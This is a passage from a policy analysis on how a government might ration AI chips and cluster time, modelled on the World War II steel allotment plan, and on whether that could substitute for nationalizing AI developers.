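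The table shows that control is more concentrated at some steps of the supply chain than at others. Three companies make nearly all the HBM, and SK hynix alone has almost half the market, according to figures from the bank Nomura in Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). At the cloud step, EconoTimes found 34 companies advertising H100s by the hour in a single week. Officials could supervise the factories far more easily than the data centres.

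TSMC is the closest equivalent of the steel mill, because nearly every advanced AI chip is made in its factories. If it accepted only orders with an allotment number, as the mills did in 1943, it could enforce a ration for most of the world. But the US government cannot command a factory in Taiwan as the WPB could command American mills. US authority over TSMC will grow as the company builds in Arizona, where one factory is already making 4-nanometre chips and five more are planned, but most of the memory for those chips would still come from South Korea.

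The US government can, however, stop foreign factories from supplying particular customers. It claims jurisdiction over many chips made abroad because they are made with American technology. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes how the Commerce Department extended its controls to HBM in December 2024. A month later, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which sets out how foundries, which make chips for other companies, and packagers should check their customers. These rules can keep TSMC from making chips for a Chinese designer, but they can't make it produce more for an American one, whereas the WPB could do both with steel.

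The government could also ration AI chips through the companies that design them. A steel company made the metal and chose who bought it, but in the AI industry TSMC makes the chips and Nvidia chooses most of the buyers. Nvidia is an American company, so it is subject to the Defense Production Act. The government could ration chips through Nvidia and a few other American designers without giving TSMC any orders, although it would depend on TSMC and the memory makers to keep supplying them.

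This would not affect Chinese designers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* puts China's supply of its own AI chips at up to 3.5 million in 2026, including about 1 million made abroad, against demand of well over 5 million. American export rules can slow the growth of that supply, but Washington cannot decide who gets the chips China makes for itself.

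### How a chip differs from a ton of steel

Once steel had been built into a ship, it was no longer available for other uses, and the WPB no longer had to think about it. An AI chip has a useful life of about six years, or up to 52,560 hours. Its owner can use it for drug research one month and for training a new language model the next. Officials who cared about its purpose would have to keep checking how it was used long after approving its sale.

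Computing time, unlike steel, can't be stored. Steel that shipyards hoarded in 1942 was still usable later, but when a cluster stands idle for a day, that day's computing is lost. Chips are easier to reassign than steel, though, because a cloud company can give a cluster to another customer within hours, while nobody could take back the plate from a half-built hull.

Cluster time comes from old chips as well as new ones. Suppose that chips last six years and that each year's production has three times the computing power of the year before, which is close to the recent pace by CNAS's account. The latest year's chips would supply about two-thirds of the computing power in use. If production were the same every year, they would supply only one-sixth. At the present rate of growth, a government that rationed only new chips could therefore control most computing power within a year or two. If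 it succeeded in slowing that growth, its control would spread much more slowly.

The WPB could measure steel in tons, but AI chips are harder to add up. American export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is based on how many operations a chip can do per second and the number of bits in each. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 has more memory, and the price of renting one has risen much faster this year. If officials allotted chips by TPP, customers would ask for the H200.

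Customers can only partly substitute one kind of chip for another. Chinese companies have bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards this year to make up for the advanced chips they can't get, according to Tom's Hardware, but those cards mostly suit simpler work.

Much of the future supply is already under contract. SK hynix has agreements of up to five years with 14 large customers, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Counting orders under discussion, it describes its HBM and ordinary working memory as effectively sold out through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). The Requirements Committee could divide each quarter's steel almost from scratch, but anyone allocating chips this way would have to override contracts signed years earlier, in some cases with companies outside American jurisdiction.

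### Who chooses the customers now

TSMC considers more than price when it allocates capacity. CNAS reports that it turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which designs Google's AI chips. It also reserves capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even when they pay less. Before it expands, it sends its own staff to check whether American data centres are being built and will have power, much as WPB staff reviewed the agencies' claims. In *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, Chen (2026) reports that people in the supply chain thought TSMC was using its bargaining power more openly by October.

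SK hynix discourages inflated orders by asking for deposits. The WPB charged nothing for an allotment, so an agency lost little by asking for too much. Some customers are also moving from stacks of 12 memory layers to stacks of 8, which can let them build more AI chips from the same supply of memory.

Nvidia decides which chips to make with the capacity it has booked at TSMC and who can buy them. In March 2026 uncertainty about American regulation held up its H200 sales to China, so it moved the capacity for those chips to its next generation, which American companies had already ordered. It has also limited Chinese companies' access to rented chips, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by Tom's Hardware. Its sales teams reportedly told cloud partners around the world that at least 51 percent of their services must go to non-Chinese customers. This unpublished quota was reportedly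 communicated verbally and covers only new deals, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

AI companies also ration computing power internally. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April that the company's most intense internal conversations were about how to divide computing power among its teams.

All these companies mainly consider profit, reliability and their relations with governments. Universities have little to offer on any of these, and CNAS warns that rising prices may shut academic researchers out. The National AI Research Resource gives researchers computing time, and Congress approved $30 million to continue it through the 2026 fiscal year. CNAS estimates that the largest cloud companies are investing about $23,000 in AI for each dollar of that funding.

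### Export licences

The US government influences who gets chips mostly by barring some buyers. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but in 2026 it allowed H200 sales there if the exporter certified that the sales would not take capacity away from American customers. CNAS doubts that any exporter could honestly certify this, since all AI chips compete for the same wafers, memory and packaging.

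The restrictions raise prices for buyers in China. A rack of servers with Nvidia's B300 chips sells for about $600,000 internationally and recently sold for $2.8 million in China, according to Tom's Hardware. Unlike the steel allotments that lapsed in 1943, legal access to a B300 is worth a great deal.

The controls covered shipments to China and to Chinese companies elsewhere, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that until November 2026 those companies could still rent chips in other countries' data centres, including in Southeast Asia. Tencent, for example, has a deal with Oracle to lease 100,000 GPUs there.

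### The rule on remote access

A rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this gap. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export licences, issued the rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

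An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s or H200s. That is a small cluster compared with the 8,000 or more of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips that the Chinese developer Moonshot had reportedly discussed renting in Europe.

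The rule also anticipates several ways around the limit, according to two law firms, in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026):

- Data centres that pool their computing count as one, so an operator can't split a large cluster among several sites.
- Renting through a middleman also counts if the computing is for a restricted company.
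- The exporter must be able to show how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't say, the exporter counts as knowing about the restricted use.
- A data centre that later starts serving restricted companies above the limit needs a licence for chips it already has.

The last provision goes further than the Controlled Materials Plan, which controlled metal when a firm ordered it. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the rule as extending chip controls from physical shipment to the remote use of computing power. The rule is the closest current American law comes to limiting cluster time, although it limits how much computing power a customer can reach at once, not the number of hours.

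The export rule applies largely regardless of what customers do with the chips. The main exception is for systems used only to recommend products or content, so a Chinese shopping site can use foreign data centres for its recommendations if the exporter files a report. A Chinese university spin-off working on crop diseases would face the same limit as a company training a military model.

The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight lists the United Arab Emirates as well, with a narrower exception. The rule makes it harder for foreign foundries and packagers to supply chip designers that Washington has not approved.

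Enforcement is untested. Data centres already serving restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security says its older rules already covered exports to a data centre if a restricted company was to be its main user, a claim that Morrison Foerster calls contestable. American officials can't directly see who is using a cluster abroad, so they depend on what exporters and data centres tell them, much as the WPB depended on contractors' bills of materials.

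The rule can take computing away from Chinese companies, but it doesn't assign it to anyone else. A Singapore group discussing Nvidia's quota told the Financial Times that it was "difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the US". If so, some chips in Southeast Asia could sit idle while American developers wait for more.

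## How would allotments of AI chips and cluster time work?

A government would need something like the Requirements Committee's quarterly division of steel to assign AI chips to particular users, and not only bar some buyers. The illustrative scheme below copies the wartime plan step by step, with invented claims and supplies. It separates new chips, which officials could control when somebody orders them, from time on installed clusters, which they would have to control day by day.

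### Allotting new chips

Allotments would cover any AI chip above a set performance level, whether the customer bought it alone or inside a server. Nvidia and the few other American designers would accept an order only if it carried an allotment number. A company that designs chips for its own data centres, as Google does, would need an allotment to install them.

Officials would count each model of chip separately, as the WPB did with carbon steel and alloy steel. If they converted every model into H100 equivalents instead, claimants would ask for whichever model the conversion undervalued.

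Government departments would claim chips for the users they know. The Defense Department could claim for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation for laboratories and universities, and the Department of Health for hospitals. Private developers and cloud companies, which buy nearly all the chips now, would also need someone to claim for them. The Commerce Department is the obvious choice because it already runs the priorities system. It is also the obvious choice to chair the committee, but the official who makes the largest claim should not also judge it.

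Suppose the committee expects a million chips next quarter and the claims add up to 1.6 million. If it cuts every claim by the same proportion, each claimant gets 62.5 percent of what it asked for. The last column shows what happens if the commercial claimant raises its claim by 50 percent and nobody checks it.

| Claimant | Claim | After an equal cut | After an equal cut, with the commercial claim raised to 1.8 million |
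|---|---|---|---|
| Defence and intelligence | 150,000 | 93,750 | 68,182 |
| Laboratories and universities | 150,000 | 93,750 | 68,182 |
| Hospitals | 100,000 | 62,500 | 45,454 |
| Developers and cloud companies | 1,200,000 | 750,000 | 818,182 |
| Total | 1,600,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The Commerce Department would then divide its chips among companies. A developer with its own data centres would be like a wartime prime contractor. A cloud company has many customers, so it would be more like the bearing maker, who got his steel directly from the WPB. It would get its chips in bulk and rent them out, and officials would no longer know what they were used for. If the government controlled only the supply of new chips, cloud companies would therefore decide much of how the chips were used.

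An allotment would also give only the right to buy chips. The Navy had money for its steel, but a university with an allotment for 1,000 chips might not be able to pay for them. Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, suggests that the government buy chips for a public cloud and use its priority power to get them ahead of other customers. The money would come from the Act's fund, which cannot hold more than $750 million apart from the current year's appropriation. Dodge thought in 2024 that the fund would buy thousands of H100s, and accepted that the purchases could displace important private users while chips stayed scarce.

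### What China does

China's government already intervenes in who gets AI chips, usually one company at a time. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that officials had begun to influence how Semiconductor Manufacturing International (SMIC), the country's largest contract chipmaker, distributed its output. They were trying to prioritize the needs of Huawei, which designs AI chips, according to the report (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025, *America's semiconductor restrictions are biting in China*).

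Giving Huawei priority leaves fewer production slots for other Chinese chip designers. In May 2026 two state security bodies certified nine domestic AI chips from seven companies for government buyers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*. All seven companies compete for production slots at SMIC, which ran at more than 93 percent of capacity in 2025.

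There is better evidence about imports of Nvidia's H200, because several news organizations have followed the approvals. Washington and Beijing each set limits.

| Reported in 2026 | Decision | H200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| January | Beijing approves purchases by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | Over 400,000 in total |
| May | Washington licenses about ten Chinese companies | Up to 75,000 each |
| July | Beijing tells AI companies that they may buy a limited number | Perhaps under 200,000 in total |
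| August | ByteDance and Tencent receive their first chips | About 10,000 each |

The January figure comes from a Reuters report relayed in TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026). Four months later none of the chips had arrived. The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips* reports that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick blamed Beijing for blocking the purchases. The 20,000 chips delivered by August were about 5 percent of the number approved in January, although that number also covered Alibaba. They were about 1 percent of the 2 million AI accelerators that suppliers shipped in China in the first half of the year, according to figures from the research firm IDC in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026).

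China's procedure resembles the Production Requirements Plan of 1942 more than the Controlled Materials Plan that replaced it. Under the July rules, a company had to tell officials how many chips it needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, then decided on each order separately. No ministry received a bulk share to divide among its programmes.

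Beijing also had a different purpose: it was limiting a chip that it could have had more of, to keep a market for Chinese ones. Nvidia had about 500,000 H200s in stock in August, mainly for Chinese customers, according to Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*, which cites the Financial Times. Officials had earlier discussed making companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidias H200*.

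*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that by August Washington allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, and Beijing wanted most of them to stay outside the mainland. Companies could put them in Hong Kong and use them remotely, but Hong Kong's data centres have a total capacity of only about 581 megawatts, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026). An H200 draws 700 watts, so if ten companies each sent 90,000 of them there, the chips alone would need 630 megawatts.

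Suppliers also ration chips. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI developer DeepSeek, said that Huawei had assigned his company 16,000 chips, whereas a very large model he described would need 200,000. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, according to OKdiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*. If it is genuine, Huawei, a private company, decided the allotment, and it is unclear whether the state was involved.

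### Allotting time on a cluster

The unit for installed clusters would be the chip-hour, again counted separately for each chip model. The government would control every cluster above some size, because those are few enough to supervise and large enough to train leading AI models. It would require each operator to set aside part of each quarter's hours, and the committee would divide that part among the claimants.

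A cluster of 100,000 chips could supply 100,000 × 24 × 90 = 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. Some chips are always broken or under repair, so if 90 percent of the hours are usable, that leaves 194.4 million. If the government reserves 20 percent of the usable hours for public users, they get about 38.9 million.

| | Chips | Days | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cluster, every hour | 100,000 | 90 | 216.0 |
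| Whole cluster, 90 percent usable | 100,000 | 90 | 194.4 |
| Public share of 20 percent | 20,000 | 90 | 38.9 |
| A large training run | 50,000 | 60 | 72.0 |
| Final training run of DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 | About 57 | 2.8 |

The public share would cover nearly 14 training runs like that of DeepSeek-V3, a model that impressed the industry with how little computing it used. The true number is higher because DeepSeek-V3 was trained on older and weaker chips than those in a new cluster. The share would not cover a run on 50,000 chips for 60 days, which needs 72 million chip-hours, or 37 percent of the cluster's capacity for the quarter.

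A larger share spread over other machines would not help. Forty separate clusters of 1,000 chips, 90 percent usable, would supply 77.8 million chip-hours in a quarter, which is enough in total. But in a large training run each chip works on part of the job and must keep exchanging results with the others, so chips in different places with slow links between them spend much of their time waiting. Developers do train across several data centres, but they first build very fast connections between them. Researchers have also trained smaller models over ordinary internet links by exchanging results less often. If that method came to work for the largest models, the number of chip-hours would matter more, and having them all in one cluster would matter less.

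An allotment for a training run would have to state the total hours, the number of chips the user gets at once, and the dates, just as the WPB had to tell mills which shapes of steel to roll.

The government could still fit the large run into a 20 percent share by borrowing from the next quarter's. Two quarters' shares come to 77.8 million chip-hours. The public user could take 50,000 chips early in the first quarter and give up nearly all its time in the second. At 90 percent availability the run would last about 67 days, during which half the cluster would be closed to its usual customers. The operator would have to move them elsewhere or make them wait. The Defense Production Act would probably protect the operator from the customers' lawsuits, but the customers would still lose the time.

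Somebody would also have to pay for the public share. At the mid-October transaction price of $2.74 an hour for an H100, it would cost about $107 million a quarter, or $426 million a year, which is more than half the maximum balance of the Defense Production Act fund.

### What research programmes already do

Governments have allotted computing time to scientists for decades, on machines they own or pay for. Their rules are tested answers to some of these problems, though on a much smaller scale.

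The US Energy Department's INCITE programme gives out up to 60 percent of the time on the largest supercomputers at its Oak Ridge and Argonne laboratories. Scientists compete for it each year and state their needs in node-hours, a node being a unit of several processors. Reviewers judge both the science and whether the team's software can use so large a machine. Frontier, the Oak Ridge machine, opened in 2022 with 9,408 nodes, each with four AMD graphics processors, or about 37,600 in all. At full availability, 60 percent of its time would be about 49 million processor-hours in 90 days. That is more than the public share in the example, but a run that needs 50,000 chips at once would not fit on the machine.

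The National Science Foundation's ACCESS programme, which began in 2022, gives researchers credits that they exchange for time on different computers, at a rate that depends on the computer. Small requests need little more than a short description, and a panel reviews the largest. Officials could use the same method to allocate several models of chip with one kind of credit, provided they changed the exchange rates when claimants all began asking for the same model.

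Europe already divides time on some supercomputers among governments. The European Union owns a share of the time on the supercomputers it helps pay for, and the countries that contributed the rest of the money divide the remainder. On LUMI, in Finland, the Union's share is half. A claimant's allotment depends on what it paid, so it gains nothing by exaggerating its needs. But a country with a good use for more time cannot get it by arguing for it.

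Britain's AI Research Resource gives researchers time on Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia processors. Together they could supply 11.8 million chip-hours in 90 days, so the 72-million-hour run would take them about a year and a half. The American equivalent, the National AI Research Resource, has $30 million this year, which would buy about 11 million chip-hours on H100s at the October price. That is less than a third of the public share for one quarter in the example.

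These programmes can refuse most of what people ask for without stopping a business, but a committee that cut a commercial developer's time would also cut the service that the developer's customers had already paid for.

### A bill of materials for research

A wartime contractor could work out how much steel a ship needed, but a research team cannot list in advance what it will need to make a discovery. The nearest equivalent to a bill of materials would have to draw on several kinds of evidence.

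The first is a calculation. Developers usually plan a training run as a number of computing operations, which officials could convert into chip-hours. Suppose a team wants to use 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which President Biden's order once required companies to report, on chips that can do at most 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. No run reaches that rate in practice. The run would need about 69 million chip-hours if the chips reached 40 percent of it, and about 56 million at 50 percent. The wartime allowance for offcuts raised the same question of how much waste to allow, but here the choice between those two percentages would change the allotment by nearly 14 million chip-hours.

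A trial would settle much of that dispute. A team could run its program on 500 chips for a week to show how close the chips come to their best rate. This would take 84,000 chip-hours, or about a tenth of one percent of the full claim. Performance per chip often falls as a team adds chips, so officials would want a second trial on a few thousand before they released the rest.

Neither test would show how much experimenting comes before the run. The 2.8 million chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3 cover only its final training, so an official who relied on that figure would have given DeepSeek too little to build the model. The best evidence for this part of the claim is probably what the team used in earlier quarters, but relying on past use favours developers that already have large clusters. A newcomer with a good idea would have no record to show, so a committee would need a reserve for newcomers.

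Judging whether the research deserves the hours is harder still. INCITE relies on scientists from the same field to make that judgment. For the largest AI models, many of the people who could judge a developer's claim work for its competitors, and the claim would reveal what the developer planned to build.

### The failures of 1942 and 1943 in a new form

Chip buyers inflate their orders even without a government scheme. According to CNAS, manufacturers that had expanded to meet double-booked orders were left with spare capacity and large losses after the pandemic shortage. Padded claims under an allotment scheme could mislead chipmakers in the same way if they took the claims as a guide to demand. Without a bill of materials to check, reviewers would have to rely on trials and past use. They could also refuse chips to anyone without a powered building to put them in.

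Hoarded chips would be easy to detect, because a company would have to store or install them, but hoarded cluster time would be harder to detect. A team that holds 5,000 chips for 30 days between experiments, in case it cannot get them back, uses up 3.6 million chip-hours. It can make the chips look busy by running a program that does nothing useful.

Unused allotments would cost more than they did in the war, because nobody can sell an idle chip-hour later. If the government reserved 20,000 chips and its users filled only 14,000, 11.7 million chip-hours would go unused in a quarter, worth about $32 million at the October price. The operator could sell that time if unclaimed allotments lapsed automatically, say two weeks before the date. The Energy Department's supercomputer centres can similarly take hours back from projects that fall far behind. The operator could also promise more time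 than it has, as the WPB did with steel. That works when many small jobs are waiting to fill the gaps, but not when one user needs 50,000 chips together.

The Dayton aircraft office padded its claims for a single metal. An AI developer could pad its claims more subtly, because a general model serves many purposes. It could ask the Defense Department for 72 million chip-hours to build a model that finds flaws in software, and the Commerce Department for another 72 million to build a commercial one. It could then train one model for both and use the spare hours as it liked. To prevent this, officials would have to number each training run and compare the departments' lists. Even then, they could not say how much of a general model's computing belonged to defence, whereas an agency could say which ship a steel plate went into.

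Chips might also stop being the main shortage. CNAS reports that Microsoft's chief concern in late 2025 was energy, while OpenAI's had shifted from power to chips by early 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the bottleneck "goes back and forth". Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million, reportedly for lack of packaging capacity. Even if a committee divided chips perfectly, a shortage of memory or electricity could therefore delay their use, as a shortage of engine parts delayed wartime landing craft.

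A rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips can draw up to 142 kilowatts, according to Nvidia figures cited in OKdiario's *Nvidia sells one chip for every four Huawei ships*. At that rate, 100,000 chips would need about 197 megawatts before cooling. The committee could release chips only to claimants with a firm date for their power supply, but if the date slipped, the chips would be at a site without the power to run them. The committee might end up scheduling electrical transformers as well, as the WPB ended up scheduling valves and motors.

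Staff are harder to allot than chips. If each chip fails on average once in five years, a run on 50,000 chips loses one about every 53 minutes, and engineers have to keep the job going after each failure. Few universities employ people with that experience. A public claimant might win a large block of time and then need a private developer to run the job, leaving that developer with much of the control.

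### Checking what the chips did

Officials could track steel allotments from the mills' shipment reports, but to track allotments of cluster time they would need to know who used which chips and when. Operators already have most of this information, because the software that assigns jobs to chips records the user, the number of chips, and the start and end times. Cloud companies bill from such records.

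American law probably lets the government demand these logs. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act allows it to survey an industry and subpoena records (Baker, 2021, *A DPA for the 21st Century*). A company can ask for its data to stay confidential, but the president may overrule the request in the interest of national defence. Baker recommends using the allocation power only in an emergency, such as a war or a decisive AI breakthrough by another country, so the government might collect the logs years before it makes any allotments.

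An operator could falsify its logs, so officials would compare them with records it does not produce, and electricity meter readings are the best candidate. At Nvidia's figure for rack power, a run on 50,000 chips draws up to 99 megawatts, which comes to about 142,000 megawatt-hours over 60 days. If the operator reports half its chips idle while its meter shows nearly full load, an inspector should visit the site. Meter readings would not expose a user who ran worthless work to keep a reservation, since the chips would draw power either way.

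An official could also use the logs to tell whether chips were training a model or answering customers' questions, without seeing the model itself. In ordinary training, tens of thousands of chips exchange data constantly for weeks, while a service for customers runs on many small groups of chips and its load varies with the time of day. This test is becoming less reliable because developers now do much of their training by letting a model attempt tasks and learn from the results, and most of that computing looks like ordinary use.

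For new chips, the simpler question is whether they are where the buyer said they would be. CNAS recommends verifying chips' locations to combat smuggling, and an allotment scheme could use the same check. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow the area. The method works only if each chip holds a secret key that its owner cannot copy to another machine, and it does not reveal what the chip is computing.

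The last step is to penalize companies that exceed their allotments. The Defense Production Act's $10,000 fine is tiny compared with the roughly $197 million it would cost to rent the 72 million chip-hours in the example. To send an executive to prison for using more than the company's allotment, prosecutors would need to prove intent, and a company could often blame a scheduling error. Officials could instead deduct the excess from the company's next allotment. That would be quicker and would take away chip time the company values, though its customers would lose service as well.

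## Could allocation take the place of nationalizing AI developers?

To allot chips, a government would need meters, logs and a committee able to resist claimants, while to nationalize an AI developer it would have to run the company. Which would work better depends on what the government wants, and advocates of public ownership differ considerably in what they want from it.

### What people want from public ownership

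In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose that the government take over the two companies if they fail as businesses. Congress would oversee their research as it oversees national laboratories, and public bodies would run their computing like water or power utilities. They expect public developers to be more open about their models, train them only on properly licensed data and refuse advertisers' money. They also want to limit the computing used for training, because rival companies now compete by making their training runs ever larger.

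*The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, argues that the public should own AI because its collective work built it. It adds that if taxpayers bail out the industry, they should get the companies in return. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with oligarchs.

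The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written in mid-2026, attributes the pressure for state control to the military's wish for assured access to the best models. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use made that wish public.

Between them, these arguments cover five aims:

- computing power for defence and public research
- a slower pace, or a ceiling, for training the most powerful models
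- protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
- less power and profit for a few companies
- public control over what models do and who may use them

Allotments determine who gets computing power and how much, so they directly affect the supply for defence and research and the pace of training. They could affect theft, private power or the behaviour of models only if officials attached conditions to them.

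### A proposal that nobody seems to have made

No one appears to have published a proposal for a Controlled Materials Plan for computing, in which a committee would divide the whole domestic supply among claimants. The closest is one of the options for computing listed in *Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. The term means a gradual increase in government control through many separate powers, without full ownership. In order, the options are compulsory reporting, caps on what one project may use, permits to buy advanced chips, a central body that approves large allocations, and public ownership of the major clusters.

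The post predicts these measures without recommending them. It predicts that the government will combine several of them to meet its security needs and take full ownership only as a last resort, partly because companies worth trillions of dollars own or supply the leading laboratories. The Cairo Review predicts a similar sequence. The government would first demand information, then set conditions on training and release, and then direct capacity and claim priority for hardware and power. It would consider a takeover only if those steps failed or a crisis occurred.

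Washington has come closest to setting fixed quantities of chips in its export rules. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 let companies from a middle group of countries buy up to 100,000 H100s or their equivalent by the end of that year, with the limit rising to 320,000 in 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*. American companies with a general authorization to build abroad had to keep at least half their computing power in the United States. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticized the rule as a sweeping intervention that dictated who could import chips, how many, and where they could use them. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, The Vanguard USA reports.

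### Computing power for defence and research

The armed forces can already get computing power by putting a priority rating on an order. They would need allotments only if they wanted so many chips that ratings alone caused chaos among other customers. Owning a developer such as OpenAI would add little, because the government would still have to decide how many chips to take away from paying customers. The public utility that Schneier and Sanders describe would face the same choice in a shortage, and they do not explain how it would decide.

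In a 2021 paper for CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, Baker proposes reserving the allocation power for emergencies. In the meantime, he wants officials to find the gaps in the law and companies to learn what to expect. His model is the Biden administration's work on COVID-19 vaccines, because the administration told industry early that it would use the Defense Production Act and then worked out needs with the companies.

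The main obstacle for public research is money. Dodge, whose 2024 paper proposes a public cloud, notes that a purchase above $50 million under Title III of the Act needs Congress's approval, unless the president declares an emergency or a critical shortfall. At $30,000 each, the top price he gives for an H100, $50 million buys about 1,670 chips. He adds that presidents often waive the limit. He hopes the cloud would serve mainly government users at first and later anyone who wanted an alternative to the big providers.

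CNAS recommended in May 2026 that Congress spend much more on the National AI Research Resource, and that exports go to allies before China. It argued that the chip shortage gives the country "greater reason to ensure every chip is put to its highest-value use". This could also justify allotments at home, but CNAS does not propose them. It would subsidize researchers and otherwise leave American buyers to compete for chips.

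Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, doubts that the government could staff a public system. He ridicules the hope of finding "more affordable mission-driven staff" in a field where private laboratories pay so much, and argues that the public sector cannot manage without private partners. The research resource seemed to be running on private cloud services when Dodge wrote. Lockwood's objection is stronger against nationalization than against allotments, since an allotment gives a university time on a machine that a company already knows how to run.

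### Slowing the largest training runs

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. Sam Altman of OpenAI also backed a deliberate pace, so that safety work could keep up. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Trump rejected the idea, citing competition with China. A later president who agreed with Amodei might see chip allotments as a ready way to slow AI development, but officials designed the wartime plan to speed up production.

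In 1943 the War Production Board allotted more steel than it expected the mills to make, partly to keep them producing at their limit. A committee that wanted to slow AI would have to allot fewer chips than the factories made, leaving a surplus that Nvidia would want to sell and developers would want to buy. During the war, a firm that got steel outside the plan took it from another programme, whose managers had good reason to complain. A developer that got a surplus chip would not be taking it from anyone, so officials would lose one of their best sources of information about cheating. They would also have to stop the surplus from going abroad.

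The cut would have to be very deep. If, as before, each year's chips have three times the computing power of the previous year's, then all the chips already installed have about one and a half times the computing power of the latest year's. Even if the committee released only half of next year's chips, they would match the computing power of everything already installed, so the total would still double in a year instead of tripling.

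A smaller allotment would not necessarily mean a smaller training run either. According to CNAS, companies that run short of computing power limit customers' use, raise prices, cut research, train smaller models or offer a worse product. Only some of these responses slow the technology's development. The table follows an imaginary developer that uses a fifth of its computing power for its largest training run.

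| Percent of the original computing power | Before | Allotment halved, training run protected | Allotment halved, everything cut equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Customers and other research | 80 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 |

A company that thinks its future depends on the next model will probably choose the middle column, and its customers will bear the whole cut.

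Officials could limit the run itself, for example to the 72 million chip-hours of the earlier illustration. But developers are learning to get the same result from fewer chip-hours. If the number needed halved each year, officials would have to lower the limit to 36 million after one year and 18 million after two just to hold capabilities where they were. They would also have to estimate the rate of improvement from information that developers keep secret.

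The WPB used direct orders, rather than allotments, to stop car production and limit what other firms could make. A ceiling on training runs is much more like those orders than like an allotment. It would also be simpler to run than allotment, because officials would need to watch only the few companies with clusters large enough to break it. The Common Dreams article, an opinion piece from October 2026, calls for similar controls: licences, independent tests before release, and legal authority to halt dangerous work. Allotments could then support the ceiling, since a committee could refuse new chips to a company that exceeded it.

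Neither allocation nor nationalization would bind developers in China, which makes many of its own chips. *Soft Nationalization* predicts that Washington will not slow its own companies without an agreement that includes China. If the government owned the American laboratories, it could more easily order them to stop, but it would have the same reason to keep them going, and their successes would be its own.

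### Chips with conditions attached

The government could also give chips only to companies that accepted certain rules. The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, shows what those rules might be. CoinGape describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside audits and security. Nobody can enforce those promises in court. But if a company needed a new allotment every quarter, the committee could ask to see its latest audit first.

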